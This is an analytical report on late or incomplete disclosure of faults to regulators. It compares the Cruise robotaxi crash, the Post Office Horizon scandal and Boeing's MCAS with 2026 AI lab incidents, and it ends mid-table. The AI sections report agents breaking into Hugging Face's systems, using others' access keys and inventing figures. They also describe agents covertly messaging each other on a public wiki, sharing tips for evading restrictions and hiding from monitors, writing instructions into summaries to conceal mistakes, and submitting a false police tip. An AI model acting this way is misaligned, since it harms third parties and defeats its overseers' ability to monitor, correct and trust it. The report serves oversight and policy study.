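At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. It could have gone on for 100 feet, but according to Luu, who published detailed notes on the case, it stopped early because one wheel was spinning against her leg and the software registered a failed wheel sensor.

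Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

Knowledge of the dragging spread quickly inside the company. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Video of the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification for another four hours. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, an engineering director, worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath it and posted this in a chat channel with 77 colleagues. By about 7 a.m. more than 100 employees had attended meetings where the dragging was discussed, including one for senior leaders, among them the chief executive, Kyle Vogt.

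Those leaders were preoccupied with the press. Early news stories had unfairly blamed Cruise for the first collision and left out the Nissan, and Cruise had spent the night trying to correct them. When the leaders learned about the dragging, they decided not to change the company's statement. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press officers kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, although senior members of the press team knew by then that it hadn't.

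Cruise misinformed regulators less directly. Before a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer about it, and planned to play the full 45-second video and wait for questions. When Wood played the video from his home computer, it kept freezing and blacking out. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to answer questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Much the same thing happened an hour later with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permit. DMV officials maintain that the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped.

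Cruise says it honestly tried to disclose the fault, but poor connections got in the way. There is decent evidence for this. Wood apologised to a colleague for "the bandwidth issues" straight after the DMV meeting, and Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. At 3:30 p.m. the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. They saw the car move again and asked whether the woman was underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes.

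Even with a bad connection, Cruise's staff could have said that the car dragged the pedestrian. A good connection might not have been enough to show it, since two people familiar with the video thought the dragging was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Some of Cruise's staff also seem to have been glad that the DMV had missed it. One interviewee recalled hearing second-hand that a participant had said "we dodged a bullet".

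The connection has no bearing on the written reports. NHTSA required an account of the crash within a day, including "post-crash details". A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging wrote the draft and sent it for approval to several people, among them the deputy general counsel, who that morning had called the dragging the biggest issue. The wording changed from "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding that the car then dragged her. In a second report a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It didn't describe the dragging to NHTSA in writing until November, after GM had pressed it to do so.

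By then the omission was public. The DMV had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and *Forbes* had reported it on 6 October, quoting a San Francisco politician. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers.

### What Cruise intended

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging would probably not have sent the video to one regulator and answered city officials' questions about it on the same day that it was deceiving another regulator.

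However, the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it didn't interview the regulators. It also missed some witnesses. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) reports that Cruise had laid off two remote operators before the firm tried to reach them, and that another operator on duty that night never heard from anyone investigating.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office announcement *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to certain terms.

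The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Prosecutors accepted that technical difficulties had kept NHTSA from seeing the footage of the dragging, and based the charge on the one-day report. A company may also admit a charge because a trial would be more expensive, so the admission is weaker evidence of any individual's state of mind than a contested verdict. Cruise's staff probably meant to give the regulators the video, hoped they wouldn't dwell on the end of it, and then filed a report that their own lawyers should have known was incomplete.

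The criminal fine was in addition to a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA in September 2024. Under that settlement, Cruise checked its earlier crash reports, and NHTSA records that it had to add details about the role or performance of the driving system to four of them. This suggests that Cruise had a habit of leaving details out of its reports, beyond this one crash. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* adds that Cruise had to meet with the regulator every quarter.

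Both fines were small compared with the other consequences. Mathews reports that Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise withdrew its cars nationwide, Vogt resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. GM, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. No one can say how much of this a frank telephone call on 3 October would have prevented, because the crash itself raised real doubts about the cars. But the DMV gave the omission as one of its two grounds for the suspension.

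Luu says that the conduct the law firm condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most. If he is right, Cruise is unusual mainly because a regulator had the power to stop its cars and investigators read its messages.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Cruise's staff knew more than they told anyone. The people who saw the fault at the Post Office reported it for years, but the company treated their reports as evidence against them.

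In 1999 the Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by ICL, which was later renamed Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches under contract, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, many called the helpline, and many remember being told that nobody else had the problem. Some paid the difference from their savings. Others were among the 736 people wrongfully prosecuted.

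Fujitsu's engineers knew that Horizon had bugs, and kept a log of known errors. In autumn 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches. It could make a branch's accounts appear to balance while the Post Office's central records showed a discrepancy. A note of the meeting lists the risks if the bug became widely known. Branches might lose confidence in Horizon, and the news might affect court cases in which sub-postmasters disputed its figures.

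In one such case, Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial for theft weeks later, that October. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had recently written a note about the bug, testified for the prosecution, but the jury never heard about the bug. The judge sent Misra, who was pregnant, to prison. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about, and that this had put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. Misra's lawyers did not see that advice until 2020. Jenkins has told the public inquiry that nobody properly explained to him what an expert witness must disclose.

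The truth came out mainly because the sub-postmasters found each other. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them in 2009, and a group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, later took the Post Office to court. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more in 2024.

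The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or at least should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that the system's data was always accurate. That finding covers both people who lied and people who didn't ask. The volume mostly concerns the harm to victims and their compensation, and leaves who was responsible to later volumes. It reports that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. By the summer of 2025, compensation had passed £1 billion, most of it from taxpayers.

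A single sub-postmaster could not have worked out what was happening, because each saw only one branch, just as each Therac-25 clinic saw only its own patients. Only Fujitsu and the Post Office could compare the branches. Telling callers that nobody else had the problem discouraged them from comparing branches themselves. The courts were also badly placed to find the fault, because English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the supplier held that evidence.

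### Boeing and MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down on its own. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. This contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

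The overseer in this case was the Aircraft Evaluation Group, a small part of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The group decided how much training pilots of older 737s needed before flying the MAX. Boeing wanted it to require only a short computer course, since simulator time is expensive for airlines. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

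Boeing had told the group that MCAS would operate only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. Engineers later extended it to much lower speeds, including those just after take-off. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, came across the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In a settlement signed in January 2021, Boeing admitted that he and the colleague then kept the change from the group. The group therefore dropped MCAS from its training report, and the pilots' manuals left it out too.

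Other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials who certified the aircraft's design that MCAS now worked at low speeds, but the officials who decided on training didn't have this information. Cruise's video also reached regulators unevenly.

Boeing's engineers intended MCAS to operate at low speed, so strictly speaking this was not a fault, and an overseer who asked only about faults would not have heard about it. Boeing also knew of a true fault. In 2017 its engineers discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX aircraft. They planned to fix it in a later software update, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash.

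Not telling pilots about MCAS may also have made their own reports less useful. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew flew the same aircraft, fought the same nose-down movements, and switched off the motor that was causing them. In the maintenance log, they reported faulty speed and altitude readings but not the nose-down movements or how they had stopped them. If they had known MCAS existed, they might have recognised what they were reporting.

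The criminal case ended without a trial of the company. The 2021 agreement was worth $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. A Texas jury acquitted Forkner in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed and that he was a scapegoat. In 2024 the Department of Justice found that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then made a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing worth about $1.1 billion, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge, though he said he disagreed with the department's decision. Victims' families challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court.

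### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's Standing General Order required the one-day report that Cruise got wrong. The agency issued the order in 2021 to learn about crashes of automated vehicles. Older rules required quarterly reports of some deaths and injuries, and only after someone had alleged a defect.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the duty to report falls on the manufacturers, developers and operators named in the order, not on vehicle owners. The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as Cruise's, does all the driving under certain conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A crash can be reportable if either kind was in use within 30 seconds of it.

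NHTSA relaxed the order in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Event | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck | One day, with an update after ten | Five days |
| Airbag deployment, or a tow-away involving an automated driving system | Five days | Five days |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly | Monthly, leaving out many minor ones, such as a bump from another car |
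| No crashes that month | A report confirming this | No report |

The deadlines start when the company receives notice of the crash. NHTSA justifies the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) by noting that companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often didn't begin for several days. It adds that most companies contact it directly after a serious crash. Cruise did so in a video call, but nobody on the call mentioned the dragging. Still, a five-day deadline would probably not have made Cruise's case any worse, because the company knew about the dragging almost eleven hours before it filed the first report and had another week before it filed the second.

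Ending the monthly reports that companies filed even when they had no crashes may matter more. A signed statement that there were no crashes is some evidence that a company is still looking for them, and NHTSA can punish the company if the statement is false. Now, when a company files nothing, it may have had no crashes, or its reporting system may have stopped working.

US agencies need approval from the White House's budget office to collect such reports, and the last approval, in March 2023, was for three years. NHTSA asked for another three years in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, and kept the order unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

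Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports extending NHTSA's crash-reporting order but objects that companies only have to report crashes of which they have "notice". NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include media reports and unverified claims, but a company that doesn't collect crash data from its cars may never receive any. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes. Manufacturers also can't be safely compared by their number of reports, because their cars differ in the data they send back. The group also objects that companies can ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential, since the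 description was the part of Cruise's report that was wrong.

The penalty against Cruise was for incomplete reports. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla over late ones, after finding that many had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Deceit and disorganisation

All three companies were defending a public position when they received the unwelcome information. Cruise was insisting that the Nissan had caused the accident, the Post Office that Horizon was reliable, and Boeing that pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training. Cruise's claim was true, which probably made it easier for its staff to feel honest while leaving out the rest of what happened.

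The evidence of deceit varies widely among these organisations. Boeing admitted that two employees deceived the FAA, but the only one who was tried was acquitted. Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. Its silence in the meetings could have been evasion, confusion or both. Its statements to the press are harder to excuse, because people who knew the car had moved kept telling reporters that it had stopped. Courts found that the Post Office had denied things that were true and withheld evidence from defendants. It is less clear how many of its staff understood this at the time, and an organisation that discourages employees from asking questions can make false statements that few of them know are false.

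Each company really was disorganised. Cruise gave its reports to a paralegal whom nobody had briefed, and Boeing's engineers hadn't told their own technical pilot what they had changed. But purely accidental confusion should produce some errors that hurt the company, and the errors that lasted mostly helped it. Cruise, for example, made sure everyone heard that a Nissan had hit the pedestrian first. This doesn't prove intent, since people check bad news more carefully than good, but it is a reason to give less credit to a company's claim that it was merely disorganised.

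An overseer rarely needs to know why a company withheld a fault before acting. San Francisco's officials learned about the dragging because they saw something odd and asked a direct question, which Cruise's staff answered truthfully. After every serious event, a regulator can put such questions in writing, such as whether the vehicle moved after it first stopped, and require an answer from a named person who has spoken to the engineers. The company then has to find out the answer if it doesn't know, and has to tell a specific lie if it wants to hide the fault. This would have worked less well with Horizon, because the Post Office gave wrong answers to direct questions about remote access for years, and the sub-postmasters needed a court order to see the error log.

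## What AI laboratories disclosed in 2026, and how late

OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the summer of 2026, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, two members of the US Congress, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

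In a similar case in May and June, another group of OpenAI's agents had filled a German wiki with thousands of messages to each other. The public learned of it in September, from researchers outside the company.

A disclosure can be late because the organisation responsible took a long time to discover the fault (the detection lag), or because it then took a long time to tell the affected party, a regulator or the public (the notification lag). An honest company with poor monitoring can have a long detection lag, but a long notification lag means that somebody inside knew about the fault long before the company told outsiders.

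### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July and, according to the law firm Steptoe, reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own logs. OpenAI had not yet realised that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives 19 July as the date OpenAI found out, while other accounts give 20 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

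OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion the day after it found out. That was fast, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and had the logs, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at its offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. The scope, which OpenAI set, was a bigger limitation. Nolan reports that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could not have found the wiki, where the agents had stopped posting by early July.

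David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the laboratories for access and have to weigh how hard they can push. His comment doesn't show that METR held back, but a company has some influence over a reviewer it can decline to invite again.

### What researchers found on the German wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched public evidence on the internet for traces of other AI agents. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and press reports call the group the Nightingale Collective. With help from an AI model, they listed kinds of websites where agents might be able to leave messages, then searched them.

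In late August the researchers came across DSEWiki, a German programmers' wiki that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They found roughly 17,000 posts there by AI agents, under more than 3,700 names.

The agents had first written to the wiki on 24 May. Their timed tasks involved looking up facts on the web, and they used the wiki to pass each other answers and links. They also shared advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their activity from human monitors.

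According to Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. On 19 June the agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ. Somebody on OpenAI's network in San Francisco first browsed the site on 21 June. The editing stopped the next day, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

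At first the link to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. But anyone can pick a username, and many companies rent Microsoft's servers. The visits from OpenAI's network were better evidence. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its.

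Other people then joined the search. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes about 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, and requests to an FBI site that publishes crime statistics. The agents took only public figures from the FBI site, but they used access keys that belonged to other people. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites. OpenAI presumably had records of what its agents had done, so it was much better placed to search than the volunteers were.

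### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

The researchers had given their findings to Reuters before they published. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cite two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier. The officials kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

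Some later accounts make stronger claims than the original Reuters article of 4 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* replaced Reuters' "officials" with "leadership". Nolan wrote that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet, a claim that is not in the Reuters article.

OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison calls this denial quite narrow. It covers the lawyers but not the other people who allegedly resisted, and it doesn't address whether officials knew. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that the company had not replied by publication when asked whether it knew before Reuters contacted it. OpenAI also gave no immediate answer when Satter of Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited.

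The date of discovery is therefore uncertain. The visit on 21 June suggests that somebody at OpenAI had found the wiki by then, but Reuters' sources say only that officials learned of it some weeks before September. Both could be true if the engineers who stopped the agents considered it a technical nuisance and didn't tell anyone senior. In that case, the information was lost at the first step, between the engineers and their own organisation.

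OpenAI says that how it disclosed the behaviour depended on how it classified it. "Misalignment" is its term for behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The company wrote that "we have treated misalignment largely as a research question". It would therefore describe such behaviour in research publications and in the documents it releases with new models. It considered the wiki similar to behaviour it had already published. It handled the Hugging Face breach through its process for security incidents because the breach had compromised the security of two companies.

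Whether a laboratory classifies an incident as a security matter or as research determines who is told about it. A security team has to ask whose systems were affected. A research team writes for other researchers, who are unlikely to include the moderator of a small German wiki. On 5 September OpenAI said it was still notifying parties whom its models had affected in less significant ways. Calling an incident research does not excuse leaving the people affected uninformed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an AI research organisation, said the technology should meet the standards applied to other high-risk scientific research.

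Willison finds a deliberate cover-up hard to believe because the evidence was on dozens of public websites. But it had been there for two months before anyone outside OpenAI connected it to the company, so staying silent might have seemed workable.

The research explanation is believable for June but much weaker after 20 July, when OpenAI knew that agents sharing tips on an improvised message board had gone on to attack another company. The wiki was a plausible answer to the question from Ryan and Casar, whatever OpenAI called it internally. The European Commission may have known more than Congress did. It confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when.

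### OpenAI's disclosure process

On 16 September, 12 days after the researchers published, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary process for such cases. Any employee can flag a possible incident and ask the company to make it public. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know, and whether it affected anyone outside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, technical staff decide whether to publish. They sort the cases into three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes.

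| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may require telling third parties or a broader safety review | None |

A published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it plans to do next. OpenAI may publish before it has fixed the problem. This is an improvement on its earlier practice, which it described as "ad hoc". It used to wait until it had several cases to put in one report.

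The framework doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish every unusual output, and the company's own employees judge which cases deserve publication, even though publication would embarrass it. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* already covered the triage, investigation and external reporting of critical safety incidents, but not less serious misalignment. The European code of practice that OpenAI has signed has a similar gap, since its deadlines cover serious security breaches and serious harm.

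The third track is the weakest part because it has no deadline, even though it is meant particularly for cases that involve third parties, the outsiders who most need a warning. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have gone there. The wiki would probably have gone there too. A harmless oddity inside the company, by contrast, should become public within about a week.

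A laboratory can tell people that something has happened before it finishes investigating, even though a complex investigation takes time and a hasty account may be wrong. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach within a day and published its technical report more than a month later. It could set a short deadline in every track for telling the affected party, and no deadline for the full report.

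### The first six reports

OpenAI published six cases along with the framework. In two of them, models altered the summaries they used to continue long tasks. An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, one instruction was to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. During training, models in the GPT-5.6 series wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes from the user.

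Another model, searching for earnings figures for a California county, used someone's exposed access key without permission. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up. In the fourth case, a model found the right answer to a question about the sizes of lakes but needed a source to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. In the fifth, models exchanged information through a software repository. In the sixth, agents told to use only local files shared them through a public file-hosting site.

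Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates for most of the six cases. OpenAI found the county and lake cases, and apparently the software-repository case too, on 25 May, 114 days before it published them. The shared date suggests that a single review found them. The lake case had probably happened months earlier, because it seems to be the one that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025. The same article dates the case of agents sharing local files online to April 2026.

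The agents first wrote to the German wiki on 24 May. The next day, OpenAI discovered that a model had put a file on the public internet without permission, but the agents remained active on the wiki for another four weeks.

### Anthropic's false tip and evaluation breaches

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for information about the murder. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

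The model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms, as Anthropic acknowledged in the report quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The false tip was clearly a fault, since nobody at Anthropic wanted the model to mislead the police. It is less clear that it was a control incident, which is an event in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that breach limits set by its operator.

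The police system flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The wiki's moderator had also taken the agents' posts for spam. Both affected parties had received the messages but had no reason to suspect an AI laboratory, so an affected party's silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the testing process that had produced it, told the police on 7 October, and published its report on 9 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. Nine days is a long time to wait before reporting false evidence in a murder case, although Anthropic may have spent part of that time looking for similar submissions.

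Anthropic had already disclosed three more serious incidents, which it found while reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In these, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July and that they dated back to April.

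In October Anthropic said it would report new cases of unintended behaviour as it found them, according to the Greek news report *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* (reporter.gr). It had told the White House and every organisation concerned about the latest ones. OpenAI's process is more specific because it sets deadlines for some cases, but Anthropic's promise puts more emphasis on telling the people affected. According to The Indian Express, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

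### The lags compared

The table lists the incidents that have enough dates to calculate at least part of the delay. Dates are in 2026 unless marked, and a dash means a needed date is missing.

| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Public | Detection lag | Notification lag | First made public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 or 20 July | 16 July | 8 or 9 days | 1 day | Hugging Face |
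| German wiki (OpenAI) | From 24 May | Probably by 21 June | 4 September | About 28 days | About 75 days | Outside researchers |
| Three evaluation breaches (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Up to four months | — | Anthropic |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days to the police, 11 to the public | Anthropic |
| File uploaded as a source (OpenAI) | Probably October 2025 | 25 May | 16 September | About seven months | 114 days | OpenAI |
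| Access key and invented figures (OpenAI) | By 25 May | 25 May | 16 September | — | 114 days | OpenAI |
| Messages in a software repository (OpenAI) | Probably by 25 May | Probably 25 May | 16 September | — | Probably 114 days | OpenAI |
| Local files shared online (OpenAI) | April | By 16 September | 16 September | Under six months | — | OpenAI |
| Mistakes hidden in summaries (OpenAI) | By 9 July | 9 July | 16 September | — | 69 days | OpenAI |
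| Instructions added to summaries (OpenAI) | By 9 August | 9 August | 16 September | — | 38 days | OpenAI |

The Hugging Face row looks odd because the public heard of the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents had caused it. The notification lag in that row is the time from OpenAI's discovery to its own statement. For the wiki, the lag ends with the researchers' report, because OpenAI hadn't told the public by then.

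The median lag before the public knew is about 72 days, and the shortest for any of OpenAI's six reports in the table is 38 days. If the cases fell into one of the first two tracks and OpenAI kept to its schedule, the new targets would bring the lag down to twelve business days, or about 16 calendar days, which is less than half the shortest lag.

Deadlines of this kind don't help companies detect faults. They would have made almost no difference to the false tip, which Anthropic disclosed 11 days after finding it. The model behind that tip was doing routine work on ordinary websites, where a company may be watching less closely than it does in a hacking test. Detection could also become harder. Nolan reports that OpenAI tested Astra, the model it began releasing in September, and found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's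 did.

### Growing candour or outside discovery

A simple count suggests that laboratories have become fairly open. Companies were the first to publish ten cases, counting Anthropic's three breaches separately, and outsiders were first with three. The companies' cases account for eight of the ten rows in the table. The other two rows are the Hugging Face breach and the wiki, which outsiders published first. NDTV names the third outside case, an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, which OpenAI acknowledged only after others had reported it.

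But the laboratories disclosed the ten cases on only three occasions, each after an outside discovery. Anthropic published its breaches two weeks after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI published its six reports in a single post 12 days after the wiki story, although it had known about at least three of the cases since May. Counted by occasion, laboratories and outsiders each made three disclosures. The cases also differ in seriousness. OpenAI volunteered a report of a model that cited its own file, while outsiders revealed the agents that broke into a company and the ones that took over a wiki.

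The disclosures that came after Hugging Face were probably not all damage control. A laboratory that sees a competitor's agents get loose should go back through its own records, and Anthropic's review of its transcripts may have begun that way. The false tip is the best evidence of candour in the list, because Anthropic could almost certainly have kept quiet about it. The tip was in a police spam folder with no name or contact details attached, and no outside researcher was likely to find it.

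All three outside discoveries concern OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that its competitors behave better. OpenAI's agents were unusually easy to identify because many put the company's name in their usernames. Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents also used a public code repository as a message board. Most of those agents ran on an Anthropic model.

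The most likely explanation combines the two readings. Outsiders showed that they could find some of these incidents, which raised the chance of discovery in the reporter's formula and made silence riskier. The companies then looked harder and published more. If this explanation is right, they may disclose less when volunteers lose interest in searching.

Disclosure has also had legal consequences, which give competitors a reason not to publish their own breaches. After the Hugging Face breach, a nonprofit sued OpenAI, 15 states demanded that the company preserve evidence, and California's attorney general reportedly opened an investigation. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

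### Why nobody can count the undisclosed cases

OpenAI has said that its six reports do not cover every misalignment case it knows about, or show how often such behaviour occurs. It therefore probably knows of at least one case it has not published, but it is very hard to say how many there are.

Comparing two lists works for a fleet of delivery robots, but it does not work here. The companies' list has ten cases and the outsiders' list has three. No case appears on both, so the basic formula divides by zero. Chapman's version gives an estimate of 43 cases in total, but that would fall to 21 if one of the outsiders' cases matched one of the companies'.

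Neither number is reliable, because the lists aren't independent. Each incident is listed under whoever published it first, so the lists can't overlap, and this makes the estimate too high. But the estimate also leaves out incidents that could never appear on either list, which makes it too low. Volunteers can search only what agents leave on public pages. They can't see a form that an agent submitted to an insurer or a file it changed on a private server, and the company may not have noticed these either. There is no way to tell which error is larger.

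A rise in disclosures could mean that agents were misbehaving more or that laboratories were catching and reporting more. To begin to tell which, an overseer could ask each laboratory for figures it already has or could easily collect, such as how many incidents employees flagged, how many went into each track, how many the company decided not to publish, and how many hours its agents ran.

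## Deciding which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and by when

US federal law left OpenAI and Anthropic largely free to choose when to disclose their 2026 incidents. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model before it causes concrete harm. Some older laws require disclosure of particular consequences. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state also requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of their personal data, but neither rule would have helped the moderator of a German wiki.

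California, New York and the European Union have written reporting rules specifically for AI.

### State and European rules

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
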